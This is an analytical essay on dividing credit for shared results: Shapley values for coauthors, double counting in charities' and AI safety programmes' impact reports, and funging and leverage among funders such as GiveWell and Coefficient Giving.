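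These games extend the two cases in the table at the start, where both groups were necessary or either was sufficient. Both games treat coauthors as interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency are enough to guarantee equal shares. The theorem gives fractional counting a reasonable basis when only the authors' names are known, but it doesn't show that they contributed equally. If Adams could have written a weaker version alone and the others couldn't, Adams's Shapley value would be larger than theirs.

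As with group A and Newton, equal shares can accompany very different degrees of dependence. If we remove Baker from a joint paper with Adams, Adams's value falls to 0 in the full obligation game but rises to the paper's whole value in the full credit game. Istrate and colleagues study such removals, partly to find the coauthors a scientist's record depends on most. They also report, with regret, that slightly modified versions of Karpov's measure have been used as minimum standards for academic posts in Romania.

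### Comparing the teams that did publish

When authors have worked in several teams, comparing those teams' results may show what each person adds. Papapetrou, Gionis and Mannila (2011), in *A Shapley-value Approach for Influence Attribution*, imagine two researchers who each have 20 two-author papers and 70 citations. The first earned 64 citations with one distinguished colleague and only 6 with everyone else. The second earned 20 with the same colleague and 50 with three other people. Fractional counting gives each researcher 35 citations, but the first has an h-index of 8 and the second an h-index of 4. Papapetrou and colleagues argue that the second is probably the stronger researcher.

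Their method approximates a Shapley value using only teams that have published together. A team's value is the average number of citations to its papers, raised where necessary so that no team is worth less than a smaller team within it. For each paper, the algorithm subtracts the value of the team without a given author from the value of the full team. If Adams and Baker have never published together without Clark, it estimates the pair's value from smaller groups that did publish and from the two authors' current scores. It then recalculates everyone's score and repeats the process until the scores settle.

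This can detect a coauthor who improves many different teams, which equal sharing can't. However, Papapetrou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores aren't guaranteed to satisfy the fairness conditions behind the Shapley value. One reason is that they apply the Shapley formula's weights to a small and unrepresentative set of coalitions. With 1,212 authors, the formula gives joining one colleague hundreds of times as much weight as joining two. A full calculation balances this out because there are about 600 times as many possible pairs of colleagues as single colleagues. But their method counts only teams that have published together, so two-author papers dominate the scores.

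Their test on those 1,212 authors mainly compared rankings. When the method used citation counts, its ten highest-scoring authors were all in the top 15 by average citations per paper. When it used PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers, its top ten ranked between 35th and 272nd by average PageRank per paper. So the method can give very different results from a simple average, but we can't tell which ranking is better without an independent record of who contributed what.

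### Dividing a university's score

Dividing a university's score among its staff is difficult in Italy's national research assessment. For 2011–2014, each university assigned every publication it submitted to only one of its authors. The evaluation agency, ANVUR, used these assignments to judge departments and recently hired researchers. A joint paper could therefore help only one coauthor's department.

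Lupia and colleagues calculated Shapley values for Sapienza as a proposed replacement. In a simplified version of their game, each researcher may submit one paper instead of two. Adams and Baker have written two papers together, with scores of 3 and 2, and Clark has a separate paper with a score of 1, so the best total is 6. If the university assigns the better joint paper to Adams, the formal scores are 3 for Adams and 2 for Baker, although they wrote the same papers. The Shapley calculation gives them 2.5 each, because whichever of the two joins first can submit the paper worth 3 and the other adds 2. Clark gets 1.

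Swapping the assignments doesn't change these shares, and neither does replacing the submission with a different set of papers that has the same maximum total. Such a replacement can, however, change an average over each author's submitted papers. In one of Lupia and colleagues' examples, it would raise a researcher's average from 7.7 to 8.5.

A computer can find the best submission for any group of researchers, so the coalition values here don't have to be guessed. But a joint paper counts at its full score even when the coalition includes only one of its coauthors. The Shapley value therefore measures what Baker adds to the university's submission given that the papers exist, not whether Adams would have written them without Baker.

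### Passing credit to earlier papers

All these methods divide credit only among a paper's own authors. *From Citations to Contributions*, by Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, also gives credit to the work a paper cites. It uses a "contribution tree", which starts with one unit of credit for the whole paper and divides it among the sections, then among the paragraphs within each section. A language model scores the parts of each section relative to one another, and the final weights are averages over repeated answers.

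The model then identifies passages within each paragraph that discuss cited work. Suppose the methods section gets 0.4 of the credit and one of its paragraphs gets a quarter of that, or 0.1. If passages that discuss two earlier papers, always citing them together, account for 60 percent of the paragraph's importance, each earlier paper gets 0.03. The remaining 0.04 counts as the paper's original contribution.

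Within a collection of papers, credit can pass further along chains of citations. Each paper starts with one unit, keeps the fraction that is original and passes the rest to the papers it cites, which do the same with what they receive. If paper P keeps 0.7 and passes 0.3 to paper Q, then Q has 1.3 units. If 80 percent of Q is original, it keeps 1.04 and passes on 0.26.

In a trial with 17 papers, a 2014 paper on machine translation received 47.5 percent of the credit that passed between papers, despite having only three citations within the collection. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer architecture behind modern language models, had six citations and received 12.2 percent. The highest total score, which includes the credit a paper keeps from its own unit, went to a paper that none of the others cited. This can happen because a paper can score well just by having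 little text about other people's work, so authors could raise their own scores by discussing their predecessors less.

For the main test, human annotators judged the sections of 50 papers and picked the four most important references in each. The best small language model had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the human section scores, compared with 0.865 and 0.799 for two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. Dividing credit by section length matched the human division slightly more closely than the best small model did, but was worse at ranking the sections.

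The results for references were weaker. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 1.72 of the four references that the annotators had chosen, and GPT-OSS-120B found 1.32. The researchers compared the small models' full division of credit among references with the answers of these larger models, so that test measured agreement between models rather than accuracy. Annotators often changed their four choices after seeing a model's output, so the human answers weren't fully independent of the models. The section scores may be good enough for a rough summary of a paper, but the evidence doesn't yet support using the reference scores to allocate money.

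### Marginal contribution or visibility

Only some of these methods involve marginal contributions, and what they measure a contribution to differs.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full counting | Participation |
| Fractional counting | Marginal contribution, if coauthors are interchangeable |
| Harmonic counting | Position in the author list |
| Shen and Barabási | Visibility of each author in the field |
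| Papapetrou and colleagues | Estimated marginal contribution to citations |
| Italian assessment game | Marginal contribution to a university's score |
| Contribution tree | Importance of each part and reference within the text |

Papapetrou and colleagues' method comes closest to measuring what a person adds to a research team. But it uses citations, which depend on visibility, so a famous coauthor may raise a team's citations without improving its research. Shen and Barabási's scores suit a historian who wants to know whom a field credits, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whom to fund next.

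Publication records also don't show whether someone else would have done the same work. If a rival team abandoned a nearly finished draft when the paper by Adams, Baker and Clark appeared, no database lists the draft, and the three authors get the same credit as they would have without a rival. A foundation that funded the work gets no credit under any of these methods, even if the paper would not exist without its money, because it is neither an author nor a reference.

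## Reporting impact when several organisations claim the same result

In its annual report, a foundation can claim every paper it paid for. The laboratory that housed the authors and the fellowship that trained them can list the same papers. *Double counting* means counting the same benefit more than once when adding up separate impact claims, and it can happen even when every report is honest.

Savoie's 2018 post on triple counting opens with an example from the 1990s, when separate groups at the World Health Organization estimated the deaths from different diseases, each with its own methods. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one lower-income country, and the sum exceeded the country's deaths from all causes. The error was noticeable because the total number of deaths was known. Charities and research programmes have no such total to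 check against, so their claims can add up to several times what they achieved without anyone noticing.

### How honest reports add up to too much

Savoie's main example is Fortify Health, then a new charity. Its founders could claim all of its impact, because it would not have existed without them. They also believed it would not have existed without support from Charity Science, where Savoie worked. The early donors, who gave on Charity Science's recommendation, had a similar claim. If all three were necessary, each could accurately claim all of the impact, and their claims would add up to 300 percent of it.

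In another of Savoie's examples, a donor discovers effective altruism through one organisation, signs pledges with two more, and gives $1,000 through a fourth. If each of the four spent $500 on reaching this donor, each can report raising $2 for every dollar spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

A reader of these reports can't tell whether the four claims of $1,000 are true. The claims are true if the donor needed to hear from all four organisations before giving, but false if hearing from any one would have been enough.

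### Ten dollars raised for twelve

A commenter on Savoie's post reduced the problem to two organisations. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spends $6 on research. The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give, spends $6 on outreach that uses the research. Together they raise $10 for charity, and neither would raise anything alone.

Each organisation has a counterfactual impact of $10, so each can report that it raised 10/6 = $1.67 per dollar spent. Together they raised 10/12 = $0.83 per dollar spent, so the charities would have received more if donors had sent them the $12 directly. Each organisation's Shapley value is $5, which gives 5/6 = $0.83 per dollar spent, the same as the joint figure.

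The $1.67 figure is still the right one for a donor who knows that GiveWell's spending is certain. If GiveWell has already paid for the research, a $6 gift to The Life You Can Save causes $10 to reach the charities. A donor who relied on the $0.83 figure would give the $6 directly to the charities, which would then receive $4 less.

If the donor has to commit before knowing what GiveWell will do, the better choice depends on how likely GiveWell is to do the research whatever the donor does. If that chance is 60 percent, the $6 raises $6 on average. Below 60 percent, giving directly to the charities is better.

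The $1.67 figure is too high if GiveWell does the research only because the outreach is funded. Suppose GiveWell gets its $6 from someone who would otherwise have given the money to the same charities. The gift to The Life You Can Save then adds only $10 − $6 = $4 to what the charities receive. A donor large enough to fund both organisations should use the joint figure, since both costs depend on that donor's decision.

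### How much the claims overlap in practice

The same commenter doubted that such cases are common. Without GiveWell, The Life You Can Save would have spent its $6 another way and still raised something, so the two impacts would probably not add up to much more than $12. Someone from 80,000 Hours made a similar point about Fortify Health. If Charity Science hadn't existed, another group might well have supported a similar charity, and the founders would probably have found other useful work.

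We can test the $12 estimate by varying what each organisation would have raised alone.

| Each would have raised alone | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum of the two impacts | Return each reports per dollar | Joint return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $20 | $1.67 | $0.83 |
| $4 | $6 | $12 | $1.00 | $0.83 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| $8 | $2 | $4 | $0.33 | $0.83 |

The reported impacts add up to $12 only if each organisation could have raised $4 alone, or 67 cents per dollar spent. Losing its partner would then reduce an organisation's return by only a fifth. That is plausible for two groups that advertise the same pledge, but less so for a research group and an outreach group that depends on its research. Even in this case, each organisation would report breaking even although the pair lost money. If each could have raised $8 alone, the reports would instead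 understate the total, accounting for only $4 of the $10 raised.

80,000 Hours' practice of rarely claiming more than 30 percent of an outcome doesn't prevent the total from exceeding 100 percent either. If three organisations each claim 30 percent, the total is 90 percent, but if five do, it is 150 percent.

Some data on overlap comes from AI safety fellowships, which train people for research or policy jobs. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined the profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them, or 21.5 percent, had done at least one other fellowship. If every fellowship counted all its alumni, about a fifth of these people could be counted more than once. The true proportion may be higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people are more likely to leave out less competitive programmes.

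So the overlap between fellowships is moderate, as the commenter would expect. But a fellowship can overlap almost completely with its funder, its host and its mentors' employers, because all of them can list the same fellows. Replaceability reduces some of these claims more than others. Another office could probably have housed the fellows, but nobody else may have been willing to pay for them.

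### A procedure for shared results

Savoie suggested that organisations publish their methods, agree on a common one and let outsiders evaluate them. For a shared result, the report could follow five steps:

1. Name the co-contributors, including funders and hosts, and describe what each one did.
2. Give the joint impact and the joint cost once. The joint impact compares what happened with a world that lacks all the named contributors, and the joint cost includes what each of them spent on the result.
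3. State each organisation's counterfactual estimate separately, along with what the others would probably have done without it.
4. Never add these estimates together.
5. If readers need a total across several organisations, give each organisation a share, and make the shares sum to the joint impact.

Suppose The Life You Can Save could have raised $4 alone by using older research, while GiveWell's research would have raised nothing without the outreach. Both organisations could then publish the same table.

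| | GiveWell | The Life You Can Save | Joint figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| Counterfactual impact | $6 | $10 | $10 |
| Counterfactual impact per dollar | $1.00 | $1.67 | $0.83 |
| Shapley share | $3 | $7 | $10 |
| Shapley share per dollar | $0.50 | $1.17 | $0.83 |

The joint impact is $10, but the two separate impacts would sum to $16. A donor who is sure that GiveWell will do its research can use the $1.67, and someone adding up the results of many organisations can use the shares.

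Organisations that often work together can agree on the shares in advance. Under GWWC's guidance for 2025, GWWC and its partners count $10,000 for the work that causes each new 10% Pledge, and GWWC counts another $5,000 for looking after the pledge over its lifetime. The guidance doesn't derive these amounts from Shapley values, but the two would match if a pledge that nobody looked after were still worth $5,000. The recruiter's Shapley value would then be the average of $5,000 and $15,000, which is $10,000. If such a pledge were worth nothing, recruitment and aftercare would each have a Shapley value of $7,500. Two partners who both persuaded the same person would still need a rule for dividing the $10,000.

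Equal splits are simpler and need less evidence. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used them in a 2020 survey that asked people what had most increased their expected positive impact. It converted the answers into percentages of all the influences respondents listed. When someone named a programme run jointly by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, each organisation got half the credit. Open Philanthropy had more trouble with its own score, and advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, because it didn't know how much respondents were crediting it for funding other organisations on the list. Under the procedure above, it would have had to decide before the survey whether funders counted as contributors.

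### What AI safety programmes report

ARENA, a five-week course in technical AI safety, follows the first step well. In the impact report on its September 2025 course, ARENA names its host, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), and credits it with helping participants meet people in the field. It also names the guest speakers and their employers. Of the 27 participants, four said they had confirmed offers of full-time technical AI safety work. Some of these offers may have been to continue work that participants were already doing, so the joint impact could be smaller than four jobs.

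ARENA gives a clearer comparison for learning, because its participants estimated how long they would have needed without the course. They guessed that learning the full content unsupervised would have taken about 10.8 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching.

A reader of an earlier ARENA report asked about the course's cost and co-contributors, noting that a £245,895 grant had paid for it, that four people had found AI safety jobs, and that some of the employers might also have been based at LISA. Dividing the grant by four gives about £61,500 per job. This figure would be too low if LISA or the employers bore other costs, and it treats the jobs as the only benefit.

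It is harder to tell how much of the outcome to credit to Kairos, which runs several programmes that bring people into AI safety. In an announcement of $50 million in new funding from Coefficient Giving, Kairos (2026) reports that about 80 people took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants and then checked each one by hand, so the count seems careful. It attributes a large fraction of the outcomes "predominantly" to its own efforts, partly because many of the 80 had attended only its programmes. But "predominantly" could mean that these people would not have found such jobs without Kairos, or that Kairos contributed more than anyone else did, and the two meanings would lead to different numbers. Kairos also doesn't say how much the programmes these 80 people attended cost. The $50 million is for the next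 two years.

Suppose that 50 of the 80 had attended only Kairos programmes, that 30 had also attended one run by another organisation, and that nobody would have got such a job without every programme they attended. Kairos would have a counterfactual impact of 80 jobs and the other organisation 30, which sum to 110, although their joint impact is only 80. If a funder of both organisations needed shares, splitting the 30 jobs equally would give Kairos 50 + 15 = 65 and the other organisation 15. Kairos could report the number of people in each group without knowing any of the counterfactuals, and a funder could see from these numbers alone how large the overlap might be.

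Organisations that start at a fellowship raise the same problem as Fortify Health. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with experienced mentors, lists Apollo Research and Timaeus among the organisations its alumni have co-founded. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS quotes two alumni on what would have happened without it. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, but Apollo's founders and early funders could make the same claim about their own contributions. Jesse Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Hoogland's answer is closer to what the third step requires, because it describes what would have happened without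 MATS and roughly when.

MATS (2026) analysed a survey answered by 123 alumni. It treats the benefits they reported as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. Twenty-one respondents said a mentor's reference was one way MATS had helped them. Many mentors work for other organisations, so the list of co-contributors should include those organisations too.

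Testimonials usually give evaluators even less to calculate with. On ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page, a 2025 fellow credits the Cambridge fellowship with a "big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*, a paper about filtering dangerous material out of AI training data, and on the strategy for publicising it. The fellow says ERA's advice led to more effort to reach people at frontier AI companies. This is useful evidence about how ERA helped, but an evaluator would still need to find out which companies would have missed the paper without ERA.

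Funders can also claim the results of the organisations they fund. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) announced about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, some of them working on catastrophic risks. It estimated the social benefit at about $5,500 per dollar, but called this figure early and uncertain. It also said that "the credit belongs to the organizations doing the work". If the grantees later report the same benefits as their own impact, anyone who adds the funder's figure to theirs will count those benefits twice.

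In an earlier report, Open Philanthropy separated total outcomes from counterfactual impact. It reported that grantees raised about $430 million in 2023–24, and estimated that their counterfactual impact was equivalent to about $160 million of its own least valuable spending. A reader could not tell from the $430 million alone how much of it donors would have given anyway.

Most AI safety programmes don't publish enough information for the second and third steps. Of the 17, Thomas-Walters found only one that gave a full cost per outcome and none that compared its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. Publishing costs would be easier than adding such a comparison, since programmes already keep accounts. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, published its impact assessment with a full cost per outcome.

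To count each person only once, organisations mostly need to share records. In 2018, a commenter on Savoie's post suggested that charities keep a joint database of donations. Kairos is now piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who have agreed to be included, and hopes it will also help track the impact of training programmes. If MATS and Kairos both recorded the same person there, a funder could see one career change instead of two. The programmes would still have to estimate whether that person would have found a similar job without either of them.

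## When one funder's grant displaces another's

A shared database can show a funder that two programmes trained the same person, but not whether somebody else would have paid for either one. Funders often support the same projects and change their plans in response to one another. *Funging* happens when one funder's grant causes another funder to give less to the same project and spend the money elsewhere. The term comes from "fungible", because a dollar from one source can replace a dollar from another. *Leverage* is the opposite effect, in which one funder's grant causes another to give more.

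GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) illustrates the two effects with a wedding registry. Once a great-aunt has bought the toaster, the other guests spend their money on something else. But if guests have bought six of the twelve place settings on the list, another guest may buy the other six to complete the set.

### The value of a displaced dollar

Suppose funder A gives a dollar to a project where each dollar does 1 unit of good. There is a chance p that funder B would have paid if A had not. In that case the project would have happened anyway, and A's dollar only frees B's dollar, which B spends on something worth r. If B would not have paid, A's dollar adds the full unit. On average:

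Impact per dollar = (1 − p) × 1 + p × r = 1 − p(1 − r)

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the impact is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Even if B would certainly have paid, A's dollar does 0.5 units of good, because it in effect pays for B's next project. Displacement doesn't reduce A's impact if that project is as good as the first (r = 1), and increases it if that project is better.

The formula assumes that B would have paid the whole cost at the same time as A. If B would have covered only part of the grant, p can stand for the fraction displaced. If B would have paid a year later, A's impact also includes the value of bringing the project forward by a year.

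### The Shapley values in the same case

If only A is present, it pays for the project, so v(A) = 1. If only B is present, it has a 60 percent chance of paying for the project and otherwise spends its dollar on something worth 0.5, so v(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If both are present, A pays for the project and B spends its dollar on the alternative, so v(AB) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

A adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.85. B adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.65. The Shapley values sum to 1.5, while the counterfactual impacts, 0.7 and 0.5, sum to 1.2.

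A's two figures differ because the counterfactual comparison always includes B, whereas the Shapley value averages that case with the one in which A comes first and displaces nobody. This halves the deduction for displacement, from 0.3 to 0.15. B gets the other 0.15 as credit because it could have provided the money.

That may be a fair way to share credit afterwards, but A should use its counterfactual impact of 0.7 when deciding where to give. Suppose A could support a second project that nobody else would fund, where a dollar does 0.8 units of good. If A moves its dollar there, B's dollar does 0.8 units on average, and the total is 1.6 instead of 1.5. If A compared its credit of 0.85 with 0.8, it would stay with the first project and do less good.

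### When a grant attracts other money

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains leverage with an invented charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills". The purchase causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its money to save 250 lives. GiveWell has handled such cases in three ways over the years.

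| Method | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's costs (2014–2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs and subtract the 250 lives (from late 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The third method measures the counterfactual impact of the charity's money. We can write it in the same form as the funging formula:

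Impact per dollar = 1 + L(1 − r)

Here L is the amount the other funder adds for each dollar given. In the pill example L is 1 and r is 0.5, so each of the charity's dollars does as much good as $1.50 spent on the programme without affecting anyone else's spending.

The choice of method can change a charity's ranking. The third method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, compared with counting all costs equally, because governments and drug companies paid about 60 percent of the costs of the programmes it supported. The same method lowered the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets, by a fifth, because other funders would have paid for some of the nets.

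*Shapley values* gives two hypothetical cases in which AMF spends $1 million on nets. In the first, its commitment leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. In the second, it leads DFID, then the British aid department, to withdraw $500,000. In both cases, the other funder's alternative use of its money is half as valuable as nets. The figures below are in millions of dollars' worth of nets.

| | Gates adds money | DFID withdraws money |
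|---|---|---|
| Value of AMF alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of the other funder alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of both | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| AMF's counterfactual impact | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| AMF's Shapley value | 1.1 | 0.875 |
| Other funder's Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.375 |

AMF's Shapley value is again halfway between the $1 million it spent and its counterfactual impact, so AMF gets half of the gain from leverage and half of the loss from funging.

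Funders can easily mistake one effect for the other. GiveWell (2011) warned that the higher a funder's claimed leverage, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging that funder. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a project and another funder gives $4 million. If the $1 million caused the $4 million, and r is 0.5, each of the foundation's dollars has an impact of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. But a funder willing to pay 80 percent of the cost might have paid all of it. In that case, the foundation's grant would only have freed $1 million for the other funder's next project, and its impact would be 0.5 per dollar. The accounts would look the same in both cases. If each funder claimed to have leveraged the other, they would be double counting.

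### How GiveWell estimates displacement

GiveWell now estimates both effects for the charities it recommends. One of its main examples is seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive medicine in the months when malaria is most common. GiveWell put the chance that another large malaria funder would have paid for the programme at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. The two possible replacements were the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, and GiveWell estimated that their money would otherwise do about 14 percent as much good as the programme.

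The formula gives a dollar an impact of 1 − 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.83 in Sokoto and 1 − 0.65 × 0.86 = 0.44 in Togo. GiveWell's overall estimates were about 30 times the value of giving people cash for Sokoto and 11 times for Togo. If Togo had the same 20 percent chance as Sokoto, its estimate would have been roughly 20 times, so displacement explains about half of the gap.

The 14 percent is approximate because r depends on the project as well as on the other funder. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) values the Global Fund's alternative spending at 4.6 times cash. That gives r = 0.23 for a programme worth 20 times cash and r = 0.115 for one worth 40 times cash. The same chance of displacement therefore reduces a grant's impact more when the programme is better.

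A commenter asked whether GiveWell treats displaced money as wasted. That assumption would be cautious for funging, because it would make the grant look worse, but generous for leverage, because it would ignore what the attracted money would otherwise have achieved. GiveWell replied that it estimates the value of the alternative in each case.

GiveWell has less evidence for p. When another reader asked whether the 20 and 65 percent were arbitrary, a staff member replied that such estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses", and that GiveWell needs a single best guess to decide on grants. It also publishes ranges. In Burkina Faso, its adjustment for funging lowers the programme's value by 43 percent, with a middle range of 23 to 64 percent. Across that range, the programme is worth between 11 and 24 times cash.

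### Which estimates have evidence behind them

The most direct evidence comes from projects that a funder considered but did not fund. GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?* followed five distributions that AMF considered in 2012 and 2013. In one, another funder committed money soon after AMF's talks ended. In two, others filled the gap six to nine months later than AMF would have. In the remaining two, people waited about 18 and 36 months longer for nets.

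If we count a gap as filled when the delay was nine months or less, p is three out of five, or 60 percent. In 2018, GiveWell estimated a 40 percent chance that a bed net distribution would go unfunded without AMF, which implies the same p. But with only five cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for our figure runs from about 15 to 95 percent.

GiveWell concluded that AMF was "not primarily displacing other funding for bednets". The five cases support that conclusion only if the delays matter a great deal. They may, because GiveWell estimated that nets last about 27 months on average, so a nine-month delay is a third of a net's life. GiveWell also noted that the reasons AMF dropped these distributions could have deterred other funders too. If so, another funder would be more likely to replace AMF in a typical distribution than in these five.

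Grant applications also provide some evidence. GiveWell has seen national malaria programmes reduce their requests to the Global Fund by the amount they expected from Malaria Consortium, the charity that runs the chemoprevention campaigns GiveWell supports. This shows that displacement happens, but not how often. GiveWell raises its estimate of p to allow for the effect, and describes the size of the increase as a very uncertain guess.

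Funders' published rules can also help. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10 percent of its malaria budget, which leaves a gap in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 11 percent of the world's malaria deaths occur. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* cites this cap as one reason for its largest grant, announced in August 2026. GiveWell expects the grant to lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets, 46 million of which would not otherwise reach anyone. The grant therefore costs $3 per net but $6 per additional net. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* adds that without the money, the national programme would probably have left out many provinces. GiveWell has only a rough idea of which ones, based on priorities drawn up by PATH, which gives the programme technical support.

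In December 2025, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* rated its work on this question 5 out of 10. GiveWell had commissioned a $197,000 outside review but had not begun a planned study of what happened to other campaigns it nearly funded. Cuts in American aid had made other funders' behaviour harder to predict, and GiveWell postponed most of the work. It also made some recent grants less dependent on estimates of what other funders will do, by requiring the recipient to return unspent money if American funding resumes before the campaign starts.

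### Donors who wait for each other

The formula treats B's plans as fixed, but B may be waiting to see what A does. GiveWell's 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill the whole funding gap of the same charity. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she can give her money to another charity she likes. The same is true for Bob, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

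GiveWell had just faced a real case, in which a donor told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor thought SCI could use up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend that its other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would end up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had about $7.3 million, which is $1 million more.

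GiveWell chose the midpoint and set the target at $6.8 million, so half of the gift added to SCI's income and half displaced money that could go to GiveWell's other charities. Suppose the donor considered those charities 80 percent as good as SCI. Each dollar of the gift would have an impact of 1 if the donor hid the plan, 0.8 if GiveWell made full use of the information, and 0.9 under the compromise. The donor would still have had slightly more impact by hiding the plan, but GiveWell discussed the compromise with the donor, and both agreed to it as good-faith behaviour.

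A commenter, David Barry, preferred to weight the two outcomes by each side's contribution, which gives a target of $6.53 million. This protects small donors less than the midpoint does, so it also gives them more reason to keep quiet.

Sempere later proposed splitting the gain from cooperation instead of the disputed money. Each side keeps the value it would have achieved alone and gets half of the extra value the two achieve together, which is the Shapley value for two players. Suppose GiveWell alone would achieve 60, the donor alone 4, and the two together 70. The gain from cooperation is 6, so GiveWell gets 63 and the donor 7. If the donor would not have known where to give without GiveWell's research, the donor alone would achieve 0, and the shares become 65 and 5.

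This takes account of how much the donor relied on GiveWell, which the midpoint doesn't. However, the two sides disagreed about the value of the same dollars, so they had no common unit for measuring the gain. Sempere proposed letting the donor buy GiveWell's share of the impact by sending part of the $1 million to a charity that GiveWell preferred. The result resembles GiveWell's compromise, with some of the money reaching SCI and the rest going elsewhere, but the exact split depends on value estimates that nobody had.

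GiveWell also had to decide when its largest donor should act. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, planned to give slightly more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the giving season and topped up each charity to its target, an individual's gift to one charity would have moved Good Ventures' money to another. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants first.

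A large funder can also promise to fill a fixed share of each gap, so that small donors' gifts add to the total. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that these gifts can still displace part of the large funder's later grants if unfilled gaps carry over to the next year. If the large funder always pays half, an extra dollar from a small donor this year makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so the large funder gives 50 cents less next year and 25 cents less the year after.

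Waiting is worthwhile only if the donors disagree about what to do with the spare money. If Alice thinks Bob's next choice is as good as her own, giving now does at least as much good as giving to her next choice would, however likely Bob is to pay. Michelle Hutchinson made a similar point in a comment on GiveWell's post, suggesting that donors with similar values should pool their information, let one of them fill the gap and send the other's money to the best remaining charity.

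### The charge that the adjustment is uncooperative

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim objects to adjusting for crowding out (funging). He calls GiveWell's model of the Global Fund "explicitly adversarial". He writes that effective altruists would generally prefer somebody else to pay for a project because that leaves more money for their own projects. He thinks funders who share a goal, such as preventing pandemics, should try to do the most good together rather than try to get one another to pay.

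The reply is that the adjustment is accurate, and that ignoring it would reduce the good the funders do together. Suppose GiveWell can pay for a programme worth 25 times cash, which the Global Fund has a 65 percent chance of funding anyway, or for one worth 15 times cash, which nobody else would fund. If the Global Fund doesn't fund the first programme, its money goes to something worth 3.5 times cash. If GiveWell pays for the first programme, a dollar from each funder produces 25 + 3.5 = 28.5. If GiveWell pays for the second, the two dollars produce 15 plus an average of 17.5 from the Global Fund, or 32.5. The formula leads GiveWell to the second programme because it counts the Global Fund's spending at its full value. It would also count a loss if GiveWell drew the Global Fund's money away from something better.

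Manheim's point that others adjust to a large funder's habits is stronger. If national programmes learn that GiveWell will fill any gap, they will ask others for less, so p will rise. This gives funders a reason to discuss their plans, though p still belongs in the calculation. GiveWell tells national programmes and other funders that it wants its money to add to the total available for chemoprevention, although it is unsure how widespread such displacement is.

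### Displacement among AI safety funders

In AI safety, p depends mostly on one organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that the organisation has provided about 60 percent of the field's funding from outside the AI companies, but that estimate counts $336 million since 2014 and is out of date. The organisation's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

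Other funders are growing too. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, a rate of about $354 million a year. On these figures, Coefficient Giving was nearly six times as large as Longview in 2025 and about three times as large in 2026. Coefficient Giving's exact share of the field is uncertain, partly because it doesn't publish all its grants.

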